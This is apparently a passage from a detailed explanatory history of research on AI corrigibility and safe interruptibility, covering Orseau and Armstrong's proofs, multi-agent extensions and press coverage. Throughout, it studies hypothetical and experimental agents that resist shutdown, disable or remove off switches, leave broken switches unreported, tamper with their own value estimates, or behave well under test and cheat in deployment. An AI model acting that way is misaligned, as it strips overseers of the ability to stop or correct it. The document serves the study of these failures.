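The second half of the document rests on a condition. If there is a non-negligible chance that AI will come to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, Russell and colleagues argued, some further research is worth paying for now, just as home insurance is worth buying although the house will probably not burn down. They then went through verification, validity, security and control again. This time the section on control is more than five times as long, though corrigibility accounts for only about a fifth of it:

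| Passage on control | Approximate length in words |
|---|---|
| Short term: vehicles, weapons and handover | 125 |
| Long term: introduction and test-beds | 75 |
| Long term: corrigible systems | 145 |
| Long term: acquiring resources | 165 |
| Long term: superintelligence and self-improvement | 300 |

In a four-sentence paragraph on corrigibility, Russell and colleagues argued that avoiding interruption is a natural instrumental subgoal. They added that seeking unconstrained situations is sometimes a useful heuristic, so the same tendency can also help a system do its job. It becomes a problem, they wrote, when people want to deactivate the system, repurpose it or change how it makes decisions. They called systems without this tendency "corrigible" and said that theoretical and practical work on them "appears tractable and useful". They suggested designing utility functions or decision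 processes under which a system would not try to avoid shutdown, citing *Corrigibility*, and developing theories of which systems avoid undesirable behaviour, citing three works by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard.

"Tractable" was generous, because the paper cited in support had tried several utility functions and found none that met all its requirements. The word is fair if it means only that researchers had a well-defined problem to start on. Both suggestions are theoretical, so the paragraph gives no example of the practical work it recommends.

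The definition is also weaker than MIRI's. It requires only that a system not avoid being switched off or changed. The system does not have to be honest with its operators, report a broken shutdown button or build only corrigible successors.

Russell and colleagues printed the paragraph in the winter issue of *AI Magazine* word for word from the version of 23 January, apart from the numbering of the references. They revised other parts, adding a question about whether autonomous weapons would appeal to oppressors and terrorists, and a reply in the conclusion to people who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

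### Resources, domestic goals and containers

Russell and colleagues next discussed another natural subgoal, acquiring resources. They counted "safety from disruption" as a resource, so the two subgoals overlap. They suggested studying "domestic" goals, which are limited in scope, and agents that heavily discount the future. MIRI made a similar suggestion about limited goals, using the term "domesticity". An agent that halves the value of a reward for every day of delay values a reward ten days away at less than a thousandth of its full value. It gains little by stockpiling resources for next month, and it also loses little if someone switches it off next week.

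Russell and colleagues placed containment under security and described it as defence against attacks from "within" a system. They wrote that if nobody solves the problems of validity and control, it may be useful to build "containers" for systems that could do harm in a less controlled environment. If a container for every kind of AI proves too difficult, designers could develop each system and its container together.

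The Future of Life Institute's longer, more detailed companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, repeats the corrigibility paragraph under the heading "Corrigibility and Domesticity" and credits MIRI's agenda among its sources. But many of its practical questions about shutdown are in the section on security, including what a machine should do automatically when an alarm goes off, how to shut down every part of a distributed system, and how to dispose of the hardware safely afterwards. That section also covers detecting an AI's intent to deceive, although MIRI had made honesty towards the programmers part of corrigibility.

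Faced with the same danger, security researchers would try to stop a system that does not cooperate, while control researchers would try to build one that has no reason to resist. The security approach is closer to existing engineering, such as virtual machines and alarms, but offers less protection against a very capable system. This is why the survey lists questions about how an AI might talk its operators into letting it out.

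The survey adds two research questions to the corrigibility passage: whether steep discounting could control an untrusted AI, and whether great uncertainty, together with "respect for the unknown", could make an agent safe. It also reports an argument that the control problem changes once systems surpass people, so success in experiments on weaker systems is not enough. On this view, researchers should run tests only after they have deductive arguments that also apply to stronger systems. If that is right, the test-beds that Russell and colleagues recommended could show that a method fails, but not that it will keep working once systems surpass people.

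### The grants of 2015

Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, announced a $10 million donation for research grants on 15 January. The call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million in a first round, with a deadline of 1 March. It lists the same four headings, but the entry on control no longer includes the question about fixing a system. Applicants would have found corrigibility only by following the references to the priorities document and the survey. According to Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the round, Dewey was closely involved in running the competition. Open Philanthropy later hired Dewey to oversee its work on AI risk.

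The Future of Life Institute announced the results that summer in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. One grant, for $250,000, went to a project led by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein that included work on corrigibility. Fallenstein proposed to improve MIRI's toy models of corrigible agents, and compared them to the multistage rocket that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky described in 1903, long before anyone could build one. The project also covered cooperation between agents and agents that are part of their own environment, so only part of the money was for corrigibility.

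Other grants dealt with human control in different senses. Roff's project was to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should mean, since governments had adopted the phrase without defining it. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that asking a person to approve every decision would become too limiting and expensive as AI improved. He proposed to study systems that do what their operator would have done if consulted. Russell received $342,727 for work on machines that learn what people want by observing them, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*.

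### MIRI's corrigibility proposal

Russell and LaVictoire sent their proposal, "Corrigibility in AI systems", to a different funder, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They therefore presented corrigibility as a security problem. MIRI's text warns that a system with reasons to resist its operators could become a superintelligent opponent in cyberspace, one that would stay hidden until it had achieved its goals and recruit people who did not know they were helping it. The plan had three phases:

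1. A framework. Standard models take the utility function as given and separate the agent from its environment. Russell and LaVictoire wanted models in which the operators, the hardware and the reward channel are all part of the environment, and in which an agent can run on many computers and build others. They hoped to have a minimal version by summer 2016.
2. Theorems. They planned to extend the shutdown problem to agents that know and observe only part of their environment, and then prove under what conditions an agent can be corrigible, or that it cannot. The first analyses were due in autumn 2016.
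3. Software. They aimed to program at least one corrigible agent and one incorrigible one in a simple setting by winter 2016, and a template for practical systems in the second year.

The researchers already had an idea for the second phase. People press a shutdown button when an agent's utility function is making it misbehave, so a press is evidence that the function is wrong. An agent that tries to maximise a human's utility, without knowing exactly what that utility is, might therefore accept the press. Soares and colleagues had doubted that this uncertainty would be enough. The researchers planned to prove that the idea worked or show that it was impossible, first treating the human as part of the environment and then treating the human and agent as two players in a game. The agent would also need to know that a command came from an authorized operator who was not being coerced.

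Russell and LaVictoire called a fully general design a "stretch goal" and wrote that it was not yet clear whether such a design was possible even in principle.

The centre funded the work, but apparently only in part. MIRI (2016) announced in its February newsletter a $75,000 grant from the centre to work on corrigibility with Russell and a postdoctoral researcher who had not yet been chosen. The funder, partners and subject match the proposal. The grant was well under half of the $200,000 requested and would have covered little more than half of the $135,000 budgeted for the postdoctoral researcher.

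The grant's results are harder to trace. Russell's group developed the idea about uncertainty in *The Off-Switch Game*, which it posted that November. The grant may have paid for some of that work, but Russell also had money for related research from the Future of Life Institute and from DARPA, the American defence research agency. Russell and LaVictoire had left the general question of when corrigible behaviour is possible for their second year, and researchers were still working on it in 2026.

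## How did interruption become a machine-learning problem?

The agents in MIRI's papers model their shutdown button and plan around it. A simple reinforcement learner does neither, but stopping it can still spoil its training, because every stop changes the rewards it learns from. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was a MIRI research associate, took up this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They presented the paper at the UAI conference in June 2016, and asked how people could repeatedly interrupt a learner without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions.

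### The robot that stays indoors

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go out and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a bigger reward. But because it often rains, someone has to shut the robot down quickly and bring it inside on half of its trips. Suppose a sorting shift earns 0.6 and a carrying shift earns 1, or nothing if interrupted. Carrying then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort.

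The robot can learn this without knowing that there is a person or a switch. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) described how the same trial and error could lead a robot to actively resist being switched off. The robot occasionally tries a random action. If one happens to block the way to the off button, that trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot becomes more likely to repeat it.

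Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had designed a correct reward function, but that interventions distort what the robot learns about how to reach its goal. In MIRI's shutdown problem, by contrast, programmers need a button because they do not trust the goal itself. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the example of a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. Whenever it strays out of bounds, they switch it off and carry it back to its starting point. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to rely on it.

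*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a note that Orseau and Armstrong cited, shows by example that deleting interrupted episodes from the training data does not always correct the bias that interruptions cause. Leaving aside discounting, one action is worth 1/2. Another leads to a result worth 2/3 or to a worse one, and is worth 1/3 on average. If people interrupt every episode that reaches the worse result, and the designers delete those episodes, only the results worth 2/3 remain for the second action. The learner then prefers that action, although it is worse and leads to more interruptions.

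### Changing the policy instead of the task

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the operator interrupts the warehouse robot, the robot follows a different rule for a while, such as "drive back inside".

If the shutdown counts as part of the world, the robot's data show that carrying boxes often earns nothing. If the operator instead overrides the robot's choice of action, the data show that the robot drove inside and earned nothing. Driving inside earns nothing even when nobody interrupts, and the robot's record of what happens when it carries a box stays accurate.

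The scheme has three parts:

- The interruption policy, π_INT, is what the agent does during an interruption. It might stop all movement or back away from a cliff.
- The initiation function, I, gives a number between 0 and 1 for each possible history, depending on whether that history calls for an interruption. It could be 1 when an operator sends a signal by remote control, or when a sensor detects the cliff.
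- The schedule, θ, caps the probability that an interruption takes effect, and changes over time.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a is:

θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90 per cent of the time and its own policy otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong stressed that θ is the probability that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the button, not the probability that a human presses it.

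They accepted this because an agent has to try every action to learn what each is worth. If interruptions always succeeded in some state, the agent would never learn what its other actions there were worth. They therefore let θ rise slowly towards 1. On the nth visit to a state, the agent might choose an action at random with probability c/√n and ignore an interruption with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m actions available, it then tries any given action with probability at least cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which guarantees that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If both probabilities shrank like 1/n, the corresponding sum would be finite and the guarantee would fail.

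With c′ = 1, the agent does not obey on its first visit to a state, but it obeys with probability 0.9 on its hundredth visit and 0.99 on its ten-thousandth. Setting c′ to 0.01 would raise the probability to 0.99 from the first visit, but the agent would then learn more slowly about the states in which people interrupt it.

### What "safely interruptible" means

After many interruptions, a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong defined this precisely by considering each moment in an interrupted agent's history. They compared the reward the agent would collect from then on by following what it has learned, without further interruptions, with the most that any policy could collect from the same point. The strong version of the definition requires the gap to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time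 does. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some schedule rising to 1 under which this happens.

The definition concerns what an agent learns in the long run and sets no limit on what it does in the meantime. It also compares policies only from the agent's current situation, so a robot that has driven off a cliff could still satisfy it if no policy would do better from the bottom.

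The best policy for an agent that expects interruptions can fail the test. Orseau and Armstrong proved this with a two-state world that fits the warehouse well. Inside, the robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 or go out for a reward of 1. Outside, it can keep working for a reward of 1 or come in for a reward of 0. Interruptions happen only outside and force the robot to come in. Each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier.

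Without interruptions, working outside forever is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, while sorting forever is worth 1.8. If the robot obeys interruptions at least half the time, going outside is worth less than 1.75. A robot that maximises its actual reward therefore stays inside and sorts. Nobody interrupts it there, and the value it gets is always 0.2 less than that of the best uninterrupted policy.

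### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and after every step they move one entry part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The algorithms differ in how they value what comes next:

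- Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next state, whatever the agent does there.
- Sarsa uses the entry for the action that the agent actually takes there. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the robot's table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions, and each update moves an entry a tenth of the way to its target. Going out is worth 2, and sorting once before going out is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Outside, carrying on is worth 2 and coming in is worth 1. The robot goes out and earns a reward of 1, and the operator then makes it come in.

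Q-learning uses the value of the best action outside, which is 2. The target for going out is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the entry stays at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2. Sarsa uses the value of coming in, the action the robot took, which is 1. Its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the entry falls to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95. If the other entries stay fixed, two more interrupted trips lower it to about 1.86, which is below the 1.9 for sorting, so the robot stays inside.

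In the long run, the entries settle at these values:

| Action | Q-learning | Sarsa, obeying half of all interruptions | Sarsa, as obedience approaches 100 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: sort | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Inside: go out | 2 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| Outside: carry on | 2 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| Outside: come in | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Sarsa learns the correct values for a robot that people will keep interrupting, but the definition requires the values for a robot that nobody will interrupt again. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with one change. Their "Safe Sarsa" computes the target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the operator has forced a different one. In the example, that action would usually be "carry on", so the target would be 2 again.

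Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, under some standard conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, rewards must be bounded, the update steps must shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent must keep exploring while its own policy becomes less and less random. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. Because of that last condition, the proof does not cover accidents from which a robot cannot recover, although preventing irreversible harm was one of the uses they had in mind for interruptions.

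They explained that the algorithms differ because Sarsa learns "on-policy", about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns "off-policy", about a different one. They left open whether every algorithm can be easily repaired, and mentioned methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists both Sarsa and one such method, policy gradient, as unsafe in their usual forms.

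The on-policy explanation was too simple. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, pointed out that Safe Sarsa is also on-policy but ends up with the same behaviour as Q-learning. The behaviour depends on whether the calculation of future value includes the overridden actions. The paper also extended the Q-learning result to any rule for changing an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its whole policy.

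In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. A supervisor tested the agent in simulation first and could stop it from exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa tried to cheat in both places, and the supervisor caught them every time. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps whichever policies earn the most total reward, learned to behave in the simulation and cheat in reality. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback, however. The algorithms that left an off switch alone also walked into a "whisky" square that made their later movements erratic, because they ignored that change to their actions as well.

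### When the interruption enters the data as part of the world

Q-learning is safe to interrupt only if the learner's data record the interruption as a change of action. Riedl and Harrison trained a Q-learner in a small grid, where it earned 10 points for each step in a target cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button, after which remote control moved the agent away from the target. The agent learned to go out of its way to disable the button. This does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, because the learner's data seem to have recorded the remote control as unexplained movements rather than as changes of action.

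Riedl and Harrison proposed a button that connects the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation, where the robot keeps working and earning reward while people move its real body. When the button is released, a copy of the agent that does not learn drives the body back to its work before the learning agent is reconnected. In their grid, this agent left the button alone and scored the maximum of 9,967 points, although its body spent 263 steps away from the target. They had no proof that the method would always work. It requires that the robot can neither tell the simulation from reality nor inspect its own wiring.

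### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

Learners that rely on finite tables are far less capable than the agents that worried Omohundro and Bostrom, so Orseau and Armstrong also looked for an ideal learner that could cope with almost any environment. The best-known candidate was AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment and plans optimally given its beliefs, but it was unsuitable because it does not explore enough to be sure of approaching optimal behaviour.

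Orseau and Armstrong used another uncomputable agent, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter had designed in 2011. It goes through a fixed list of possible worlds and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. From time to time it takes random actions for a while, in case that world is the wrong one. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often and stopped it from changing its plan between bursts of exploration. The extra exploration allowed θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where t is the number of steps. Without it, θ would have had to rise as 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, the agent obeys about 93 per cent of interruptions under the faster schedule and about 62 per cent under the slower one.

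They prove that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every computable environment without randomness. Evidence never rules out the true world, so the agent moves down its list only a finite number of times. If it settled on a false world that led it to act badly, a long enough uninterrupted burst of exploration would eventually expose the mistake. Such bursts never stop occurring, because θ rises slowly.

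Orseau and Armstrong offered the result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down. It shows that an agent with unlimited learning ability can accept interruptions if its designers make it plan as though it will never be interrupted again. But their two-state example shows that an agent that accounts for future interruptions in its plans may choose to avoid them.

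### A problem that suited the conference

*Safely Interruptible Agents* appeared at UAI, which the Future of Humanity Institute called one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning. *Corrigibility* had introduced its own model, but this paper built on work that UAI reviewers already knew. Its main results concern Markov decision processes, the field's standard model, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It analyzes Q-learning and Sarsa, both textbook algorithms, and its proofs adapt convergence theorems from 1994 and 2000. The interruption scheme also resembles "options", an existing method for temporarily handing control to a different policy.

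Armstrong said in the institute's announcement that interruptibility was also useful for many current agents, especially when they should not learn from particular experiences in training. He added that the wider machine-learning community was not very aware of safety problems of this kind.

MIRI described the work on safe interruptibility as an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility. Utility indifference was meant to stop an agent from caring whether its programmers changed its goals, while safe interruptibility concerns changes to the agent's everyday behaviour. Work on this narrower question produced theorems within two years of *Corrigibility*, but it did not cover the case of an agent with the wrong goal.

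It also left out interruptions that an agent knows about in advance. Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour at two o'clock every night. People would want this agent to prepare so that the pause did little damage to its current tasks, but an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again does not prepare. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might require a completely different solution.

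### The "big red button"

News outlets described the work differently. Business Insider reported that Google had developed a "big red button" to stop AI from causing harm. Newsweek said the paper's methods could one day save humanity from an AI apocalypse. BBC News, in *Google developing kill switch for AI*, reported a framework that would allow humans "to always remain in charge". The BBC cited a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing as an example of a machine that had learned to override people. Orseau and Armstrong had mentioned that program only to show that learners find unwanted shortcuts to reward.

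Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* explained the warehouse problem fairly well, but concluded that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The proofs actually require the agent to ignore some interruptions while it is learning, and they assume that the designers have already built a working button. Journalists did not invent the phrase "big red button", which appears in the paper's abstract, where an operator has to press it.

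Orseau was more cautious and told the BBC that no system would ever be foolproof and that this was one of the first steps. MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic" in its June newsletter. Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *Interruptibility* that, contrary to "uninformed media coverage", the paper did not solve the general problem of an AI that tries not to be switched off, because an advanced agent might foresee an interruption before experiencing one.

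*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an AI agent's actions, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. It recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises tests in which some leading language models did interfere with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

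### Several learners at once

Four researchers at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, extended the theory to groups of agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017). They began by correcting the press again, writing that the technical challenge is training an agent not to avoid a kill switch, not installing one. They presented the work in December 2017 at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

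In their example, two self-driving cars drive on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely despite the small penalty. Adam's brakes still work, but he no longer dares to use them, even when there is snow on the road. A malicious Adam could also use interruptions to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

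Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm does not solve this. Bob's car is never interrupted, so its algorithm treats Adam's braking as ordinary traffic behavior. The 2016 definition is also hard to apply, because it compares an agent with the optimal policy. The best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and cars that keep adapting to each other may never settle on stable policies.

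El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore looked at single learning steps. Their property, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions:

1. There is a schedule θ, rising to 1, under which the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the current tables, state and action, the probability of each possible update does not depend on θ.

They proved that suitable schedules exist for any number of agents. One example is θ = 1 − c′/log t, with random exploration shrinking as c/log t. Convergence is very slow, but they designed the schedules for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and expected faster ones to work in practice. Even under these conditions, interruptions can make some updates more frequent than others, and so steer the group towards one stable pattern of behaviour when several are possible.

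Whether a group meets the second condition depends on what its members can observe. If every agent sees what all the others do, it can keep a separate table entry for each combination of actions. Bob's car then learns what happens when Adam's car brakes and when it does not, and how often Adam's car brakes does not distort either entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents satisfy the definition when they use Q-learning or an update like Safe Sarsa's. But the tables grow quickly, since ten cars with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations.

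Agents that record only their own actions fail, even in a very simple game. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. When the first agent chooses 0, it earns a reward only if the second is not interrupted, explores, and picks 0. If the second agent explores 20 per cent of the time, the probability of a reward is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 when the probability of interruption, θ, is 0.9. The first agent's updates therefore depend on how often people interrupt its partner.

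The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, so that they can all discard that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this restores the property. Discarding these steps avoids the bias in the earlier counterexample, where an episode's result determined whether it was deleted. In their model, the decision to interrupt comes before the step's outcome and does not depend on it, so the remaining steps are a fair sample.

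In an EPFL press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, Alexandre Maurer, one of El Mhamdi's three co-authors, said that the method would work even with the Terminator. The proofs cover only agents that use finite tables and can observe the full state of their world. A neural network might adapt too closely to the states that interruptions push it into, and El Mhamdi and colleagues suggested that training it more often on memories from long uninterrupted stretches would probably help.

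## Is a safely interruptible agent also corrigible?

A safely interruptible agent is only partly corrigible. It does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions, but it has no reason to be honest with its operators, repair a broken switch or build helpers that stop on command. The table compares the agents in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs with Soares and colleagues' five requirements for the shutdown problem and four informal criteria.

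| What corrigibility asks for | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement 1: an incentive to shut down after a press | Fails, although the agent stops | An override stops it, with a probability that approaches 1. The agent gains nothing by stopping. |
| Requirement 2: no incentive to prevent a press | Meets in the long run | It learns the values for a world without interruptions, where blocking the switch gains nothing. |
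| Requirement 3: no incentive to cause a press | Meets in the long run | The same values give no reward for a press. |
| Requirement 4: only obedient subagents and successors | Not covered | The model leaves out building other agents and self-modification. |
| Requirement 5: otherwise maximise N | Meets in the long run | The definition demands near-optimal behaviour. |
| Criterion 1: tolerate or assist correction | Meets in part | It tolerates a temporary change of behaviour. The definition leaves out changes of goal. |
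| Criterion 2: no manipulation or deception | Not covered | The definition measures reward, not what operators believe. |
| Criterion 3: repair or report broken safety measures | Fails | To an agent that expects no interruptions, a repair is wasted effort. |
| Criterion 4: preserve the ability to correct it | Fails | It would give up its switch for any gain in reward. |

Q-learning does better on requirement 3 than the utility function in *Corrigibility*. That function counted only the cases in which the button wasn't pressed, which led an agent to build an arm that pressed its button whenever a coin landed tails. A Q-learner keeps the interrupted cases in its data. It earns 10 on heads and 0 on tails whether or not it builds the arm, so the arm adds nothing to its average of 5. Deleting interrupted episodes, which *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* warns against, would bring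 the problem back. If the agent built the arm, only the heads episodes would remain in the data, so building it would seem to be worth 10.

### An agent that foresees its first interruption

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions that have already happened. An agent that can plan may not need the experience.

Suppose that nobody has interrupted the warehouse robot before. It earns 1 for a full shift of carrying boxes, nothing for an interrupted one and 0.6 for a shift of sorting. The robot reads in its manual that operators will stop half of its carrying shifts by radio, and that removing the radio receiver takes one shift. Over 100 shifts, it can expect to earn 50 from carrying, 60 from sorting, or 99 from removing the receiver and then carrying, so it removes the receiver. A corrected learning rule such as Safe Sarsa's would not have prevented this, because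 there had been no interruptions to correct for.

This sabotage would not violate Orseau and Armstrong's definition. From the second shift on, the robot carries boxes just as the best uninterrupted policy would, so there is no long-run gap in reward. In their two-state example, the robot that stayed inside failed because avoiding interruptions kept lowering its reward. A robot that left its switch alone but never learned to carry boxes would fail too. The definition requires that interruptions not spoil learning, and it rules out resistance only when the resistance lowers reward in the long run.

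The learners in the proofs leave the receiver alone because they calculate as if nobody will interrupt them. Such a robot expects a reward of 100 from carrying, and only 99 if it first spends a shift on the receiver. Q-learning and AIXI cannot represent being interrupted. Arbital's *Utility indifference* page calls this a kind of "blindness" that is unlikely to be typical of an artificial general intelligence.

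Even a strong learner can be blind in this way. Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent can learn about any deterministic, computable world, yet it accepts interruptions. Their model makes the override part of the agent rather than part of the world, so the agent can learn everything about its world without discovering the override. But in a real warehouse, the receiver is a physical object that a robot can find and remove.

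Yudkowsky also argued that a sufficiently advanced AI that could examine itself and knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep that code. Arbital's page similarly separates two goals. An AI should neither prevent nor cause a press of the switch, and it should choose to keep the switch working when it can rewrite itself. Orseau and Armstrong addressed only the first goal.

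### No reason to maintain the switch

An agent that is indifferent to interruption has no motive to keep the switch working. Suppose the receiver breaks on a robot that plans as if nobody will interrupt it. Reporting the fault would take a tenth of a shift and lower the robot's expected reward from 100 to 99.9, so it does not report it. Or suppose the receiver works but is heavy, and removing it would raise the reward for each of the remaining 99 shifts to 1.02. The robot would then expect 99 × 1.02 = 100.98 instead of 100, so it removes the receiver, even though it has no objection to being stopped.

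*Corrigibility thoughts I*, an online post, argues that the same neglect affects ordinary decisions. In its example, an AI maximises paperclips, but its operators will almost certainly switch it to staples later. The AI can buy shares in a paperclip company and either keep or give up the right to sell them. Keeping the right is equivalent to hiring a corrigible subagent to manage the investment, and giving it up is equivalent to hiring an incorrigible one. A rule that applied only to subagents would therefore not cover the AI's own decision about the shares.

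Suppose one option is worth 100 in paperclips and leaves the AI free to change course. Another is worth 101 in paperclips but minus a million in staples, because it destroys the staple company and most of the rest of the world. An AI that values only paperclips takes the second option. A general preference for flexibility doesn't reliably prevent this, since a disastrous option can also leave many choices open. The post concludes that the AI must care at least a little, from the start, about every goal it might later be given. Here, weighting staples just over one millionth as much as paperclips would be enough. A safely interruptible agent gives weight only to its current goal.

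### When the objective is wrong

Safe interruptibility can work against the operators if the reward function is wrong. Suppose the reward counts boxes moved and ignores boxes crushed, and an operator stops the robot fifty times for crushing them. Once it has learned its task, a safely interruptible robot goes back to crushing boxes after every stop, just as if nobody had intervened. Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function, in which case the robot should ignore the stops. But an operator whose reward function is faulty would want the robot to treat the stops as evidence of a mistake.

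Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built the model in *The Off-Switch Game* around that idea and called the two sets of results "complementary". They asked when an agent's best policy is to let a human turn it off, whereas Orseau and Armstrong asked when turning an agent off does not interfere with its learning the best policy. An agent can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other.

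### What researchers said about the relation

Before the interruptibility paper appeared, *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* (Armstrong, 2016) presented the two as separate properties. Interruptibility was "safe policy change", and corrigibility was "safe value change", meaning the agent wants neither to avoid nor to trigger changes to its values. This sense of corrigibility is much narrower than the four criteria, since it leaves out honesty and repairs. Armstrong listed methods for several kinds of learning agent and concluded that finding one to fit any particular agent was generally not too hard.

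In February 2017 Yudkowsky instead called interruptibility a "subproblem of corrigibility", as seen from a machine-learning paradigm. He also called it a "modern-day shadow" of the problems that more general and reflective agents would pose.

"Subproblem" fairly describes the research question, but the formal property is not strictly part of corrigibility, because a cooperative agent can lack it. If the agent that people stop at two o'clock every night were cooperative, it might put down its load at ten to two. Under the best uninterrupted policy it would keep working, so the cooperative agent gets slightly less reward every night and never meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition.

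In *Double Corrigibility*, Armstrong (2016) also identified a problem with the compensation that an indifferent agent receives when its goal changes. An agent that knows a change is coming can increase this compensation by altering the part of itself that estimates what each goal is worth. Honest estimates of 50 for the old goal and 8 for the new one would give it 42, but altering them to 60 and 5 would give it 55. Armstrong proposed a second compensation to cancel the gain from such tampering.

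An anonymous commenter replied that an AI should seek out corrections, rather than merely be indifferent to them. An AI that knew its model of human values was only approximate would treat a shutdown button as a sensor that could deliver valuable information, which would give it the missing motive to keep the button in good repair. Armstrong objected that the proposal relied on hard-to-define conditions, such as the person at the button being sane, well informed and uncoerced. He thought corrigibility was useful because other parts of the design might be flawed.

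In the discussion, Paul Christiano preferred an AI that accepted correction because it was uncertain about human values and its own reasoning, though he said concrete proposals for this did not quite work. His second choice was an AI that satisfied people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it follow direct instructions. He called adjusting the utility function "at best plan C". Armstrong agreed that better understanding would reduce the need for such adjustments.

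### The case for the narrower property

Soares and colleagues said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. Safe interruptibility, by contrast, is defined precisely enough that researchers can prove whether an algorithm satisfies it. El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the definition to groups of learners, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* added a practical test.

These results were possible partly because the model left out the hardest cases. Nayebi later proved that no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent meet all five requirements across a class of environments where the agent can, among other things, permanently replace its rewards with a high constant or shut down. Orseau and Armstrong's agents cannot rewrite their rewards this way. The theorems are still useful for training present-day learners, where an operator may need to intervene thousands of times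 and the immediate danger is biased data.

Engineers can supply some of what the definition lacks through measures that do not rely on the agent having an incentive to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends controls that range from throttling or pausing an agent to isolating or fully terminating it. It also makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

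### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separated several properties that earlier work had often run together. In their model, an AI acts, a human may then request a shutdown, and the AI acts again. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might influence whether a user asks it to stop, or open a new window after being told to. They defined three conditions:

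- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the system and any subagents shut down with certainty. This includes requests that the human would not normally make.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with the system shut down.
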